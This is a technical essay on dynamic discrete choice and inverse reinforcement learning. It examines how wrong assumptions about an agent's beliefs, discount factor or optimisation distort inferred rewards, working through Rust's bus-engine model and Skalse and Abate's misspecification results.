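# Relaxing Rational Expectations and Perfect Optimisation in Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning

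## Inferring rewards from choices, and the two assumptions it rests on

Dynamic discrete choice (DDC) models and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) are methods for inferring what a decision maker wants from the choices they make over time. The data are sequences of situations and actions, such as a worker accepting or refusing job offers, or a driver picking one street after another. Both methods estimate a reward function (economists call it utility), which assigns a number to each action in each situation. Econometricians developed DDC models in the 1980s, and Ng and Russell introduced IRL to machine learning in 2000. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both literatures and find that they reached nearly the same mathematics from different starting points.

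Their purposes differ more. Economists mostly want counterfactuals, which are predictions of behaviour under rules or prices that did not apply when people made their choices. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, so there is little evidence from its past on what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues inferred car owners' preferences under the high tax and then computed how people would respond to other rates. Machine learning researchers more often want a reward function for training a system. Barnes and colleagues inferred route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, calls economics an "inference culture" and reinforcement learning a "control culture".

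In both fields, the analyst must first specify a behavioural model, which is a rule for how an agent's wants lead to choices. The standard model assumes that the agent holds correct beliefs about the consequences of each action and takes the best action given those beliefs. If the real agent violates either assumption, the analyst can fit the choices perfectly and still infer the wrong reward.

### Harold Zurcher's buses

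The standard example is Rust (1987), *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*. Harold Zurcher was superintendent of maintenance at the Madison Metropolitan Bus Company in Wisconsin. Each month, for each bus, he either kept the engine running with routine maintenance or replaced it with a new or rebuilt one. Rust had about ten years of monthly records and used those for the 104 most recently acquired buses to infer what Zurcher thought the engines cost to run.

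The problem is a Markov decision process, a repeated choice in which the current state contains everything about the past that matters for the future. Such a process has these parts:

- The state s is the mileage since the last engine replacement, which Rust divided into 90 cells of 5,000 miles.
- The action a is to keep or to replace.
- The reward r(s,a) is minus the operating cost at that mileage if Zurcher keeps the engine. If Zurcher replaces it, the reward is minus the replacement cost and the operating cost of a fresh engine.
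- The transition probabilities p(s'|s,a) govern next month's mileage. In the pooled data a bus stayed in its cell with probability 0.35, moved up one cell with probability 0.64 and moved up two with probability 0.01. Replacement sends the count back to zero.
- The discount factor β is the weight on next month's rewards relative to this month's.

An agent maximising the expected discounted sum of rewards can find the best plan by solving Bellman's equation, V(s) = maxₐ [r(s,a) + β Σₛ' p(s'|s,a) V(s')], where V(s) is the value of being in state s and behaving optimally from then on. For the bus engine, the best plan is to replace the engine once its mileage passes a cutoff.

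That answer does not fit Zurcher's records. The mileage at replacement ranged from 82,400 to 387,300, which no single cutoff can produce. Rust concluded that Zurcher was acting on information missing from the data, and added a shock ε(a) to the reward of each action in each month, which Zurcher sees but the econometrician does not. For example, a driver might report that a bus is running smoothly, which favours keeping the engine, or every service bay might be full, which makes replacement less attractive. Zurcher still follows a fixed rule, but the rule depends on both mileage and shocks, so his choices look random to anyone who sees only the mileage.

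### From rewards to choice probabilities and back

To get usable formulas, Rust assumed that the shocks are independent across actions and months and follow a Gumbel (type I extreme value) distribution with mean zero and scale σ. He also assumed that, given the current mileage, this month's shocks carry no information about next month's mileage or shocks. This last condition is strong, and Rust rejected it in a test for the newer buses, though not for the 1975 models.

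Write b(s'|s,a) for the transition probabilities that the agent believes in, whether right or wrong. Then the agent's values satisfy

(1) Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β Σₛ' b(s'|s,a) V(s')

(2) V(s) = σ log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/σ)

and an observer who sees only the state sees each action with probability

(3) π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/σ) / Σₐ' exp(Q(s,a')/σ).

Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a now, before adding the shock. Equations (1) and (2) together form the soft Bellman equation. It differs from Bellman's own equation in having a smooth "log-sum" where the original has a maximum, and the two coincide as σ shrinks to zero. Equation (3) is the multinomial logit formula of economics, which machine learning researchers call softmax. Taking logarithms of (3) for two actions and subtracting gives the step on which all the inference depends:

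(4) σ log[π(a|s)/π(a'|s)] = Q(s,a) − Q(s,a').

Equation (4) converts observed choice frequencies into differences in value. For the 1975 buses, the replacement probability in Rust's fitted model levels off at about 7 per cent a month by 450,000 miles. With σ set to 1, the value of keeping the engine therefore exceeds the value of replacing it by log(0.93/0.07), or about 2.6 units. The actual replacement cost is $7,513 and its estimated value is 10.075 units, so one unit is worth about $750. In the model, then, Zurcher values delaying replacement by another month at a little over $1,900 even when the engine is very worn, before any shocks are included.

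The same conversion let Rust explain why Zurcher replaced engines earlier on the newer buses, even though those engines cost about 25 per cent more. Rust estimated that Zurcher perceived monthly maintenance costs as rising by $3.75 for every 5,000 miles on the newer buses and by only $1.70 on the older ones.

### The same equations from entropy

IRL researchers derive equations (2) and (3) without hidden shocks by assuming that the agent chooses action probabilities q(a) directly and receives a bonus for spreading them out. The bonus is σ times the entropy of the choice, H(q) = −Σₐ q(a) log q(a), which is largest when all actions are equally likely. In each state s, the agent picks q to maximise Σₐ q(a) Q(s,a) + σH(q). The first-order condition is Q(s,a) − σ log q(a) − σ − η = 0, where η is the multiplier on the constraint that the probabilities sum to one. So q(a) is proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/σ),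 which is equation (3), and substituting this into the objective gives equation (2).

The derivation from shocks uses two facts about Gumbel variables. The largest of several independent Gumbel variables with a common scale is itself Gumbel, with a mean given by the log-sum, and the softmax formula gives the probability that any one of them is the largest. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, works through the derivations from shocks and from entropy for σ = 1 and proves that, with the same reward and discount factor, both models give the same Q, the same choice probabilities and the same distribution of observed histories. No amount of data on states, actions and next states can therefore distinguish an agent with hidden shocks from an agent with a taste for entropy.

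In maximum causal entropy IRL, developed by Ziebart and colleagues, the analyst starts with the expert's average discounted "features", such as time spent on motorways, and looks for the least committal choice probabilities that reproduce them. Maximising entropy subject to that constraint again gives softmax, and the Lagrange multipliers on the features are the weights of a linear reward function.

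### Three readings of apparent randomness

The interpretation of the randomness still matters because it affects whether the agent's choices count as mistakes. In the DDC reading, the agent makes no mistakes, because the shocks are real payoffs and an outsider who could see them would predict every choice. In the entropy reading, the agent also optimises, but its objective includes an extra entropy term. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about the entropy of their own choices as such, but they point to a result by Matějka and McKay in which softmax choices arise because information is costly. That result covers a single choice, not a sequence.

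Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir proposed in 2007, treats the randomness in choices as error. The agent plans with the ordinary Bellman equation, which uses a maximum, and the analyst puts the resulting Q into the softmax formula. The agent therefore sometimes slips, less often when a slip would lose more value, but its plan does not allow for future slips. The log-sum in equation (2) exceeds the maximum by up to σ log|A|, where |A| is the number of actions, so a state with two equally good options is worth 0.69σ more in the soft version than in the ordinary one. An analyst who picks the wrong version will either count this premium for having options as part of the reward or miss it.

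Rust had already rejected the error interpretation in 1987. He found it "internally inconsistent" to derive a decision rule by assuming that someone optimises, and then fit it by assuming that the same person departs from it at random. That is a fair objection to a model that claims perfect optimisation, but it is weak evidence about how people behave, since they may well make mistakes.

### How estimation works

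The most direct method solves the agent's whole problem anew for each trial set of parameters. In Rust's nested fixed point algorithm, the analyst first estimates the transition probabilities from the mileage records alone. An inner loop then solves equations (1) and (2) for a trial set of cost parameters, and equation (3) gives the probability of each observed choice. An outer loop adjusts the parameters to make the observed choices as likely as possible. Solving the 90-cell problem once took about a minute on an IBM PC of the time. The work in each step of the inner loop grows with the cube of the number of states, so the method becomes slow on large problems. Classic maximum entropy IRL runs essentially the same double loop, raising the weight on a feature when the expert collects more of it than predicted under the current reward.

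Hotz and Miller found in 1993 that the analyst can avoid the inner loop. In their two-step method, the analyst first estimates the choice and transition probabilities directly from observed frequencies. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, these frequencies are enough to compute, just once, the discounted features that an agent can expect to collect after each action, together with a correction for the shocks. Q is then linear in the unknown weights, so the analyst can estimate them with an ordinary logit. The estimates are noisy because the first-step frequencies are unreliable in states that the agent rarely visits. Aguirregabiria and Mira later showed how to reduce this noise by using the estimated rewards to update the choice probabilities and repeating the procedure.

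Model-free methods also avoid estimating the transition probabilities. Adusumilli and Eckardt (2019), in *Temporal-Difference estimation of dynamic discrete choice models*, use a reinforcement learning technique that adjusts the estimated value of each state-action pair towards the current payoff plus the discounted value of the state-action pair observed next. They tested it on 1,000 simulated samples, each with 1,000 buses over 30 periods. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, use neural networks and so can handle very large state spaces. Squaring the gap between a predicted value and a single observed outcome penalises random variation in the outcome as well as prediction error, so they estimate that variation separately and subtract it.

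### Where the two assumptions enter

Rational expectations is the assumption that the agent's beliefs equal the true transition probabilities:

b(s'|s,a) = p(s'|s,a) for every s, a and s'.

It enters at equation (1). The agent weighs the future by b, and the analyst, who cannot see b, puts p there instead.

Perfect optimisation is the assumption that in every period the agent takes the action that maximises Q(s,a) + ε(a), where Q solves equations (1) and (2) under the agent's own beliefs. Equation (3) uses this assumption to turn values into choices. Equation (2) also depends on it, because the value of tomorrow's state is calculated on the assumption that the agent will choose optimally tomorrow too, and knows this today.

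The assumptions are separate. Someone can plan flawlessly on false beliefs, or know the odds exactly and plan badly.

Model-free IRL relies on rational expectations even though it never estimates p. The next states in the data are draws from p, so any method that averages values over them implicitly uses p in equation (1). Suppose the analyst knew the agent's Q and V exactly. Subtracting the discounted average of V over observed next states from Q would still give a reward that is off by β Σₛ' [b(s'|s,a) − p(s'|s,a)] V(s'), so the analyst would mistake the agent's misjudgement of the future for a preference. Lee, Sudhir and Wang's study of serialised fiction, which Rawat and Rust discuss, is an example. A reader decides whether to pay for the next episode by guessing what is in it, but the estimation uses the episode's actual content. Rawat and Rust call rational expectations a strong implicit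 assumption of model-free IRL, and one that may be dubious.

Beliefs can also enter the model outside b. Rust's operating cost includes the probability of an unexpected engine failure multiplied by the cost of that failure, including lost customer goodwill. The probability and the cost could not be separated using the available records. If Zurcher overestimated the risk of breakdowns, his error would appear in the model as a higher cost of running old engines, and no check on the mileage probabilities would reveal it.

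### Different rewards, identical behaviour

Even under both assumptions, choices do not determine the reward uniquely. Equation (4) gives only differences in Q between actions in the same state. Zurcher's problem has 180 unknown rewards (90 states and two actions) but only 90 free choice probabilities, one per state, leaving 90 degrees of freedom in the rewards.

The leftover freedom has an exact form. Take any function h of the state and define a new reward

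r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + β Σₛ' p(s'|s,a) h(s') − h(s).

With correct beliefs, putting r_h into equations (1) and (2) lowers Q(s,a) and V(s) by the same amount, h(s), so the differences in equation (4) and the choice probabilities don't change. The new reward subtracts h(s) for the current state and adds the discounted h(s') for the next one. Along any path these terms cancel, except for the first h(s), which no action can change. Ng and colleagues described this in 1999 as potential-based reward shaping. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, add that, conversely, every reward that implies the same behaviour within the softmax model has this form.

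One member of the family is trivial. Setting h equal to V gives r_h(s,a) = σ log π(a|s), so the reward for an action is proportional to the logarithm of how often the agent chooses it in that state. This reward fits the data perfectly but fails as soon as the transition probabilities change, because the shaping terms cancel only under the old ones. Fu, Luo and Levine showed this kind of failure with a simulated four-legged "ant". When they disabled two of its legs, a controller from a method that mixes reward with dynamics stopped working altogether, while a reward with the shaping term removed let the ant learn a new way to crawl. Their guarantee that the shaping term can be separated from the reward covers only deterministic transitions and rewards that do not depend on the action.

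Economists usually remove the freedom with an anchor action, an action a₀ whose reward the analyst takes as known in every state. Equations (1) to (3) then give

V(s) = r(s,a₀) + β Σₛ' p(s'|s,a₀) V(s') − σ log π(a₀|s),

which is one linear equation per state and has a unique solution for V. From there Q(s,a) is V(s) + σ log π(a|s), and equation (1) yields every remaining reward. Both of these calculations use p in place of b, so an error in the agent's beliefs can enter through the anchor as well as through the action under study.

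Some anchors are easy to defend. In the fiction study, a reader who leaves the series gets nothing more from it, so leaving has a reward of zero. Others are conventions, and an analyst cannot detect a bad one from the data, because the model fits equally well whatever number they assign. IRL researchers often do without an anchor. Kang and colleagues' explanation is that economists want the exact reward for use in counterfactuals, while IRL researchers can be content with a set of rewards compatible with the data.

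Rust relied on functional form, assuming that replacement costs the same at any mileage and that operating cost follows a simple curve. The result of his test of whether Zurcher looked ahead depended on the shape of that curve. With operating costs that rise in a straight line, a model with β = 0.9999 fitted the pooled data significantly better than one with β = 0, in which Zurcher ignores the future. When Rust let the cost curve take any shape, the two models fitted exactly equally well.

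### Reasons for the assumptions, and Simon's objection

Of the three reasons given for assuming correct beliefs and optimal choice, only learning is a reason to think the assumptions are true. Rust noted that Zurcher had more than 20 years' experience in bus maintenance and a job to protect, whereas subjects in laboratory experiments often lack both the time and the incentive to learn. Rust also showed Zurcher several fitted replacement curves and asked which looked right. Zurcher chose the ones that flatten out at 7 or 8 per cent, in line with the preferred models. This supports the fitted description of his behaviour, but he could have recognised his own habits just as well if his beliefs were mistaken.

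Experience is also limited in some situations. *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (2021) reports that the bus data contain more than 1,150 observations for estimating next month's mileage for buses below 50,000 miles, but only about 220 for those above 300,000. Rust dealt with this by assuming that monthly mileage does not depend on the odometer reading. A wrong belief about mileage would probably do little harm here, since at the estimated costs the hidden shocks drive most decisions. *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* therefore uses much higher costs to make the uncertainty matter. But the learning argument has trouble even where people have plenty of practice and incentives. Anderson and colleagues attribute suboptimal serving by professional tennis players to distorted beliefs about their chances.

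The second reason is tractability. If b equals p, the analyst can estimate the transition probabilities separately and then treat them as known, and optimal choice with Gumbel shocks gives formulas where other models would need heavy computation. The third is identification, which is whether unlimited data would determine the unknowns. Without rational expectations, Zurcher's beliefs alone could involve 90 × 89 × 2 = 16,020 unknown probabilities, and the analyst would still have only 90 choice probabilities from which to infer them. Rational expectations replaces these beliefs with transition probabilities that an outsider can measure, which explains why analysts want the assumption but is not evidence that Zurcher satisfied it.

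Herbert Simon objected to the assumption that people optimise. He argued that they are boundedly rational and satisfice, meaning they settle for an option that is good enough instead of finding the best. Rawat and Rust see support for this in chess, where the program AlphaZero beats every human, so humans evidently do not play optimally. Chess is an extreme case, whereas an experienced manager might solve a problem with 90 states and two actions well by intuition. Simon's objection is stronger for larger problems, which the newer neural-network methods are designed to handle.

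Rawat and Rust find relatively little work on inferring the rewards of boundedly rational agents, or on determining whether satisficing comes from an inability to optimise or from false beliefs. For example, suppose a manager replaces engines at 200,000 miles when waiting until 280,000 would be cheaper. The manager may overestimate how often engines break down, or may just have settled on a round number.

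## How a wrong assumption about the agent distorts the inferred reward

When an analyst misjudges an agent's beliefs or patience in the softmax model of equations (1) to (3), an exact formula gives the error in the inferred reward, and the size of that error can be bounded from the choice data alone.

### The size of the error

The formula is simplest when one action ends the problem, as when a reader drops a serial for good. Call this action exit and set its value to zero. Equations (2) and (3) together give σ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s) for every action, a difference that reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage of the action, as Rawat and Rust point out. Since Q(s,exit) = 0,

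(5) V(s) = −σ log π(exit|s).

An agent who rarely leaves a state must value it highly, and the analyst can compute how highly from the exit rate. V already reflects the agent's beliefs about the future, right or wrong, so the analyst does not need to know those beliefs yet.

Beliefs become necessary in the next step, when the analyst splits the value of an action into an immediate reward and a discounted future. Rearranging equation (1) gives

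(6) r(s,a) = V(s) + σ log π(a|s) − β Σₛ' b(s'|s,a) V(s').

The first two terms come straight from the choice data. If the analyst uses p instead of b, only the last term changes, and the inferred reward r̂ has the same error as in model-free IRL:

(7) r̂(s,a) − r(s,a) = β Σₛ' [b(s'|s,a) − p(s'|s,a)] V(s').

An optimistic agent puts too much weight on valuable states, which makes this sum positive. The agent stays because it overestimates its prospects, but an analyst who assumes rational expectations concludes that it enjoys staying.

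Both sets of probabilities sum to one, so equation (7) depends only on differences in V between states. If the agent values all the possible next states equally, its expectations about them don't affect its choices, and the error is zero. Otherwise the error is at most β times the gap between the highest and lowest V, times the amount of probability that the agent assigns to the wrong states. By equation (5), that gap is σ times the logarithm of the ratio of the highest exit rate to the lowest, so an analyst can calculate the largest possible error without knowing the agent's beliefs.

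A wrong discount factor does a different kind of harm. If beliefs are correct but the analyst assumes β₁ when the true factor is β₀, the error is

(8) r̂(s,a) − r(s,a) = (β₀ − β₁) Σₛ' p(s'|s,a) V(s').

The error from assuming the wrong level of patience depends on the level of V, so it remains even when all states are equally valuable. When exit is worth zero, V is always positive because the exit rate is below one. An analyst who assumes too little patience therefore always overstates the reward for staying.

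### A machine that may break down

In an example with σ = 1, an owner decides each month whether to keep operating a machine or exit for good. The owner exits with probability 0.1 when the machine is running and 0.5 when it is broken. By equation (5), a running machine is worth −log 0.1 = 2.303 to the owner and a broken one is worth −log 0.5 = 0.693. The value of continuing with a running machine is log(0.9/0.1) = 2.197.

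How much of that 2.197 is immediate reward depends on what the owner expects. If the owner believes that the risk of a breakdown is 0.1, the expected value of next month's machine is 0.9 × 2.303 + 0.1 × 0.693 = 2.142. With β = 0.95, the reward is 2.197 − 0.95 × 2.142 = 0.163. Other assumptions give other answers:

| Discount factor | Believed risk of a breakdown | Implied reward for continuing to run |
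|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.13 |

All three rows fit the same choices perfectly. The inferred rewards in the first two rows differ by 0.95 × 0.3 × (2.303 − 0.693) = 0.459, as equation (7) implies, and those in the first and third by 0.45 × 2.142 = 0.964, as equation (8) implies. With β = 0.95 and no assumption about beliefs, the reward could be anywhere from 0.01, if the owner is certain that the machine will keep running, to 1.54, if the owner is certain that it will break. The data therefore establish little more than that continuing has a positive reward.

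Now suppose that the owner believes the risk is 0.1 while the true risk is 0.4, and that a broken machine stays broken. The true reward for continuing is 0.163 with a running machine and 0 − 0.95 × 0.693 = −0.658 with a broken one. Then the owner learns the true risk. A broken machine is worth as much as before, but the value V of a running one must now satisfy

V = log(1 + exp(0.163 + 0.95 × (0.6V + 0.4 × 0.693))).

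The solution is V = 1.547, so the probability of continuing falls from 90 per cent to 1 − exp(−1.547) = 0.787, or about 79 per cent. The owner therefore exits more than twice as often. An analyst who assumed rational expectations would predict no change, because in that model the owner already knew the risk.

The same analyst can also predict a change in behaviour that does not occur. Suppose the manufacturer improves the machine and cuts the true risk from 0.4 to 0.1. The owner already believed it was 0.1, and so still continues 90 per cent of the time. But the analyst, using the inferred reward of 0.62, predicts a rise to 99 per cent.

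A wrong discount factor distorts predictions too. Suppose the owner has correct beliefs and a discount factor of 0.95, but the analyst assumes 0.5. If the risk rises from 0.1 to 0.4 and the owner knows it, the analyst predicts that the owner will continue 87 per cent of the time, but the true figure is again 79 per cent. The analyst has attributed too much of the owner's behaviour to immediate reward, and so underestimates how much the owner will respond to the higher risk.

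These errors arise even with unlimited data, so collecting more observations of the same kind would not reduce them. An, Hu and Xiao also found bias when they imposed rational expectations in a simulation.

### When the anchor action does not end the problem

Many decision problems have no action that ends them. When Harold Zurcher replaced an engine, the bus went back into service, so the value of replacing depended on what he expected of the new engine. If the value of the anchor action a₀ depends on expectations in this way, wrong beliefs also distort the analyst's solution for V.

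Let D(s) be the analyst's value for state s minus the agent's own. Subtracting the agent's equation for V from the analyst's gives

D(s) = β Σₛ' [p(s'|s,a₀) − b(s'|s,a₀)] V(s') + β Σₛ' p(s'|s,a₀) D(s'),

and the error in the reward for any action becomes

(9) r̂(s,a) − r(s,a) = β Σₛ' [b(s'|s,a) − p(s'|s,a)] V(s') + D(s) − β Σₛ' p(s'|s,a) D(s').

The first term is the error from before. The two new terms are potential-based shaping with h = −D, so they affect predictions only when a new policy or technology changes p. The analyst can therefore misjudge the reward for every other action even if the agent is wrong only about the anchor action.

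Equation (9) simplifies when the anchor sends every state back to the same starting point, as engine replacement does. D is then constant across states, and the error is the belief error for the action in question minus the belief error for the anchor. A manager who is too optimistic about both old and new machines may cause little distortion, because the two errors partly cancel. A manager who is optimistic about old machines and pessimistic about new ones causes more distortion than equation (7) alone suggests.

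If the discount factor is wrong, D is again generally nonzero, because the analyst also needs a discount factor to solve for V.

### A distance between rewards

Equations (7) to (9) cover two mistakes in one model. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate have developed a theory meant to cover any mistake in the behavioural model. They introduced it in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023). *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) adds a measure of how large the resulting error is.

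Suppose that the agent's choices follow a rule g while the analyst assumes a rule f. Each rule turns a reward into a policy, meaning a full set of choice probabilities. With unlimited data the analyst arrives at a reward r̂ for which f(r̂) = g(r). Skalse and Abate call f ε-robust to misspecification with g if it meets four conditions:

- Whenever f(r₁) = g(r₂), the distance between r₁ and r₂ is at most ε.
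- Whenever f(r₁) = f(r₂), the distance is also at most ε, so the analyst would do well if f were correct.
- Every policy that g can produce, f can produce too, so the analyst never meets data that the model rules out.
- The two rules differ for at least one reward.

The first condition is the most important, and its meaning depends on how one measures distance. Euclidean distance is a poor choice. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 moves it a long way without changing the ranking of policies. A tiny reward and its negative are very close together, yet they rank all policies in opposite orders.

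Skalse and Abate instead use a distance called STARC, which first removes the differences that should not count. One of these is potential-based shaping. Another arises because they let the reward depend on the next state as well, as r(s,a,s'). If the machine breaks with probability 0.1, then paying the owner 9 units more after a breakdown and 1 unit less otherwise leaves the expected reward unchanged. They call this kind of change redistribution. The distance between two rewards then takes three steps to compute:

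1. Among all the rewards that differ from the original only by shaping and redistribution, find the one with the smallest sum of squares.
2. Divide it by its length, which removes the overall scale.
3. Do the same for the second reward, and take half the Euclidean distance between the two results.

The STARC distance between two rewards is 0 if they rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. A small distance between the inferred and true rewards guarantees that optimising the inferred one loses little true reward, while a large distance means that the loss can be large in the worst case. Any other measure with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

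A distance of 0.5 is large. It corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between two rewards, and it is also the distance between any informative reward and one under which all policies are equally good. Skalse and Abate describe rewards at this distance as nearly orthogonal, but by their formula orthogonal rewards are 0.71 apart.

For comparison, the machine owner's true reward and the one inferred under rational expectations are about 0.20 apart when we use the true transition probabilities and treat exit as a third state where nothing more happens. This error would not harm someone who wanted the reward only to automate the decision, because both rewards, leaving the shocks aside, make it best to keep a running machine and abandon a broken one. The error does harm when an economist uses the inferred reward to predict how the owner will react to news.

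### What the standard models tolerate

In 2023, Skalse and Abate asked when the inferred reward would have exactly the same optimal policies as the true one or, more strictly, rank all policies in the same order. They answered this for the three most common behavioural models in IRL. They did not yet use a distance between rewards.

The first model, strict optimality, tolerates no misspecification by either standard. Even when the model is correct, the analyst can infer little about the reward from it, because two rewards can have the same best action in every state and differ in every other way.

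The Boltzmann-rational model, which underlies Bayesian IRL, gives the right optimal policies for any agent who takes every action some of the time and takes the best actions most often. The agent's mistakes need not follow the softmax formula. If the analyst needs the right ranking of all policies, however, the model can be wrong only about the value of σ.

Maximum causal entropy, and so the standard DDC model, also tolerates only a wrong σ by the stricter standard. Skalse and Abate give no simple description of what it tolerates by the looser standard. An agent of this kind values keeping its options open, so it may choose another action more often than the one that would be best for an agent who never randomised.

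A wrong σ is harmless because it only rescales the reward. It doesn't affect answers in dollars either, provided economists know one price. For example, any error in σ would have cancelled out when Rust converted his units into dollars.

Allowing a small STARC distance makes the conditions less strict. Both softmax-based models are then ε-robust to exactly those agents who behave as the model would with a slightly different reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives a version in which a tolerance of ε = 0.1 allows the reward to change by up to about 20 per cent of its length, after removing shaping and redistribution. This condition is exact but hard to check, because applying it requires knowing the agent's true decision rule.

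### Arbitrarily small errors in β and p

Skalse and Abate proved in 2024 that a nearly correct discount factor and nearly correct transition probabilities do not guarantee a nearly correct inferred reward, contrary to their own guess a year earlier. If a behavioural model's predictions are unaffected by reward shaping, as in all three standard models, the model is not ε-robust to a wrong discount factor for any ε below 0.5. This holds however close β₁ is to β₀, provided the agent's actions have some effect on the next state. A similar theorem covers wrong transition probabilities, even if they are wrong for only one action in one state.

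Suppose an agent can go straight to a destination or make a detour, and its reward function is changed to include a reward of 95 for starting the detour and a penalty of 100 for leaving it one step later. For an agent with a discount factor of 0.95, the two cancel out because 0.95 × 100 = 95, so its behaviour doesn't change. An analyst who assumes a discount factor of 0.90 values the pair at 95 − 90 = +5. If the signs are reversed, the agent still behaves the same way, but the analyst values the pair at −5. Multiplying both amounts by 1,000 increases the analyst's error from 5 to 5,000, which can outweigh everything else in the reward.

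The general argument has the same form as equation (7). Shaping that leaves the agent's choices unchanged uses the agent's beliefs, while the analyst's idea of harmless shaping uses p. The difference between the two is

β Σₛ' [b(s'|s,a) − p(s'|s,a)] h(s'),

which is equation (7) with h in place of V. The gap between b and p may be tiny, but h can be as large as one likes. Taking a very large h and then its negative produces two agents who behave identically and whose rewards, judged by p, are almost opposite. Since those two rewards are nearly 1 apart, whatever single reward the analyst infers must be nearly 0.5 or more away from one of them.

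Rewards that spread the same expected payoff differently across outcomes can also lead to the same choices. Suppose two owners both believe that their machine breaks with probability 0.1, when the true probability is 0.4. The first is insured, receiving 10 units after a breakdown and paying 0.93 in months without one. The second pays 10 units after a breakdown and receives 1.29 otherwise. Both expect about 0.16 from continuing, so they make the same choices. At the true probability, however, the first owner would gain 3.44 on average from continuing and the second would lose 3.22. Choices made under the mistaken belief cannot reveal this difference, however many are observed.

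Economists often avoid this by writing the reward as r(s,a), an average over next states. Skalse and Abate note that this loses nothing while the transition probabilities stay fixed, but that the average changes if those probabilities change. They also show that, even if the analyst's behavioural model is perfectly specified, for every true reward there are others that fit the choices equally well but lead to very different behaviour under a new discount factor or new transition probabilities.

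### Small changes in the choices

Even if the assumed policy is always close to the agent's actual policy, the inferred reward may be far from the true one. Skalse and Abate prove that the inferred reward is guaranteed to be close only if the model maps very different rewards to noticeably different policies. No continuous model does so for all rewards, and both softmax-based models are continuous.

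Their proof relies on agents whose reward is tiny compared with σ. Such an agent chooses almost at random, so reversing the sign of the reward hardly changes its choices. Setting a minimum size for the reward does not solve the problem, because a large reward can consist almost entirely of shaping terms that no choice can affect.

This result is less alarming than it first appears, because an analyst would expect to learn little about preferences from near-random choices and can see in the data when choices are near-random. Suppose one could rule out rewards that are almost zero after removing shaping and redistribution, as well as rewards above some maximum size. The map from the remaining standardised rewards to policies would then be continuous and one-to-one on a closed, bounded set, so its inverse would also be continuous. For every ε, the error would stay below ε if the policy change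 were small enough, though the change might have to be very small.

Near-certain choices are a more practical concern. Equation (5) contains the logarithm of the exit rate, which is sensitive to small changes in the rate when exits are rare. In the machine example with β = 0.95 and a breakdown risk of 0.1, raising the exit rate of a running machine from 10 to 11 per cent lowers the inferred reward by 0.025. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, a tenth of that increase, lowers the reward by 0.10, four times as much. An owner who occasionally exits by mistake could easily cause a difference of that size.

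Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give a more hopeful answer. They bound the error in the inferred reward under a condition called strong log-concavity. In general, this condition requires the logarithm of the likelihood to curve downwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere. The likelihood then has a sharp peak, so a small error in the model can move the peak only a short way.

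Skalse and Abate object to this approach for three reasons. Hong and colleagues measure the error by Euclidean distance, which has the problems described above. They also assume that a single reward fits the data best, which is false in most applications unless the analyst adds restrictions. Finally, Skalse and Abate find strong log-concavity "rather opaque" and note that Hong and colleagues leave open whether to expect it in typical circumstances.

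The first two objections are weaker in econometrics, where the analyst usually fixes σ and an anchor, which gives the scale a meaning and makes the reward unique. The third is harder to answer. In a single choice between two options with σ = 1, the log-likelihood has curvature π(1 − π) in the difference in value. This is 0.09 when the agent picks one option 10 per cent of the time, but only 0.001 when it does so 0.1 per cent of the time. The curvature therefore has no positive lower bound unless one keeps the choice probabilities a fixed distance from 0 and 1. In a dynamic problem, the values are also nonlinear functions of the rewards, so the log-likelihood may not even be concave.

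### Whether the worst cases are typical

ε-robustness is a worst-case standard. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that one badly behaved pair of reward functions is enough to violate it, even if the inference works well for most others. The detour example, with its enormous offsetting rewards, looks like such a pair.

In their longer treatment, they argue that their negative results on the discount factor β and the transition probabilities p apply to every true reward, however ordinary. Each has an indistinguishable partner that differs greatly from it under another β or p, so excluding strange true rewards would not remove the problem. They also show that a learning algorithm's preference for some rewards over others cannot restore the guarantee when the set of indistinguishable rewards is this varied.

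But the partner may be strange, and an analyst may have good reason to exclude it. Skalse and Abate acknowledge in all three papers that restricting the set of possible rewards might weaken the negative results. Economists impose such a restriction whenever they use an anchor. If exit is worth zero in every state, h must also be zero in every state, since shaping would otherwise change the reward for exit. If the reward also does not depend on the next state, the insured and uninsured owners are ruled out. The error in equation (7) remains, but for any given set of choices it shrinks in proportion to the error in beliefs.

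So the disagreement is about whether the restrictions are true. A correct anchor ensures that slightly wrong beliefs produce only a slightly wrong reward, but an incorrect one does not. IRL researchers who use flexible rewards without an anchor are closer to the situation in the theorems, so they have good reason to follow Skalse and Abate's advice to check inferred rewards carefully or use algorithms designed to withstand misspecification.

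In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) used simulations to study how often reward inference goes badly when it rests on a mistake about which options the agent considered. In their example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper and larger packet on the shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. In the softmax model the error can be extreme, because equation (4) gives an infinitely low value to any option the agent never picks, even if the agent never saw it.

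Freedman and colleagues simulated a person demonstrating a path across a grid with a goal and patches of lava. The person picks the best path from one set, while the robot assumes the person chose from a different set and infers a reward from the demonstration. The researchers sorted the mismatches into five classes, according to how the two sets overlapped and whether the person's set included the best path overall, and ran 24 trials in each. They measured how much worse the robot did than one that knew the person's true options.

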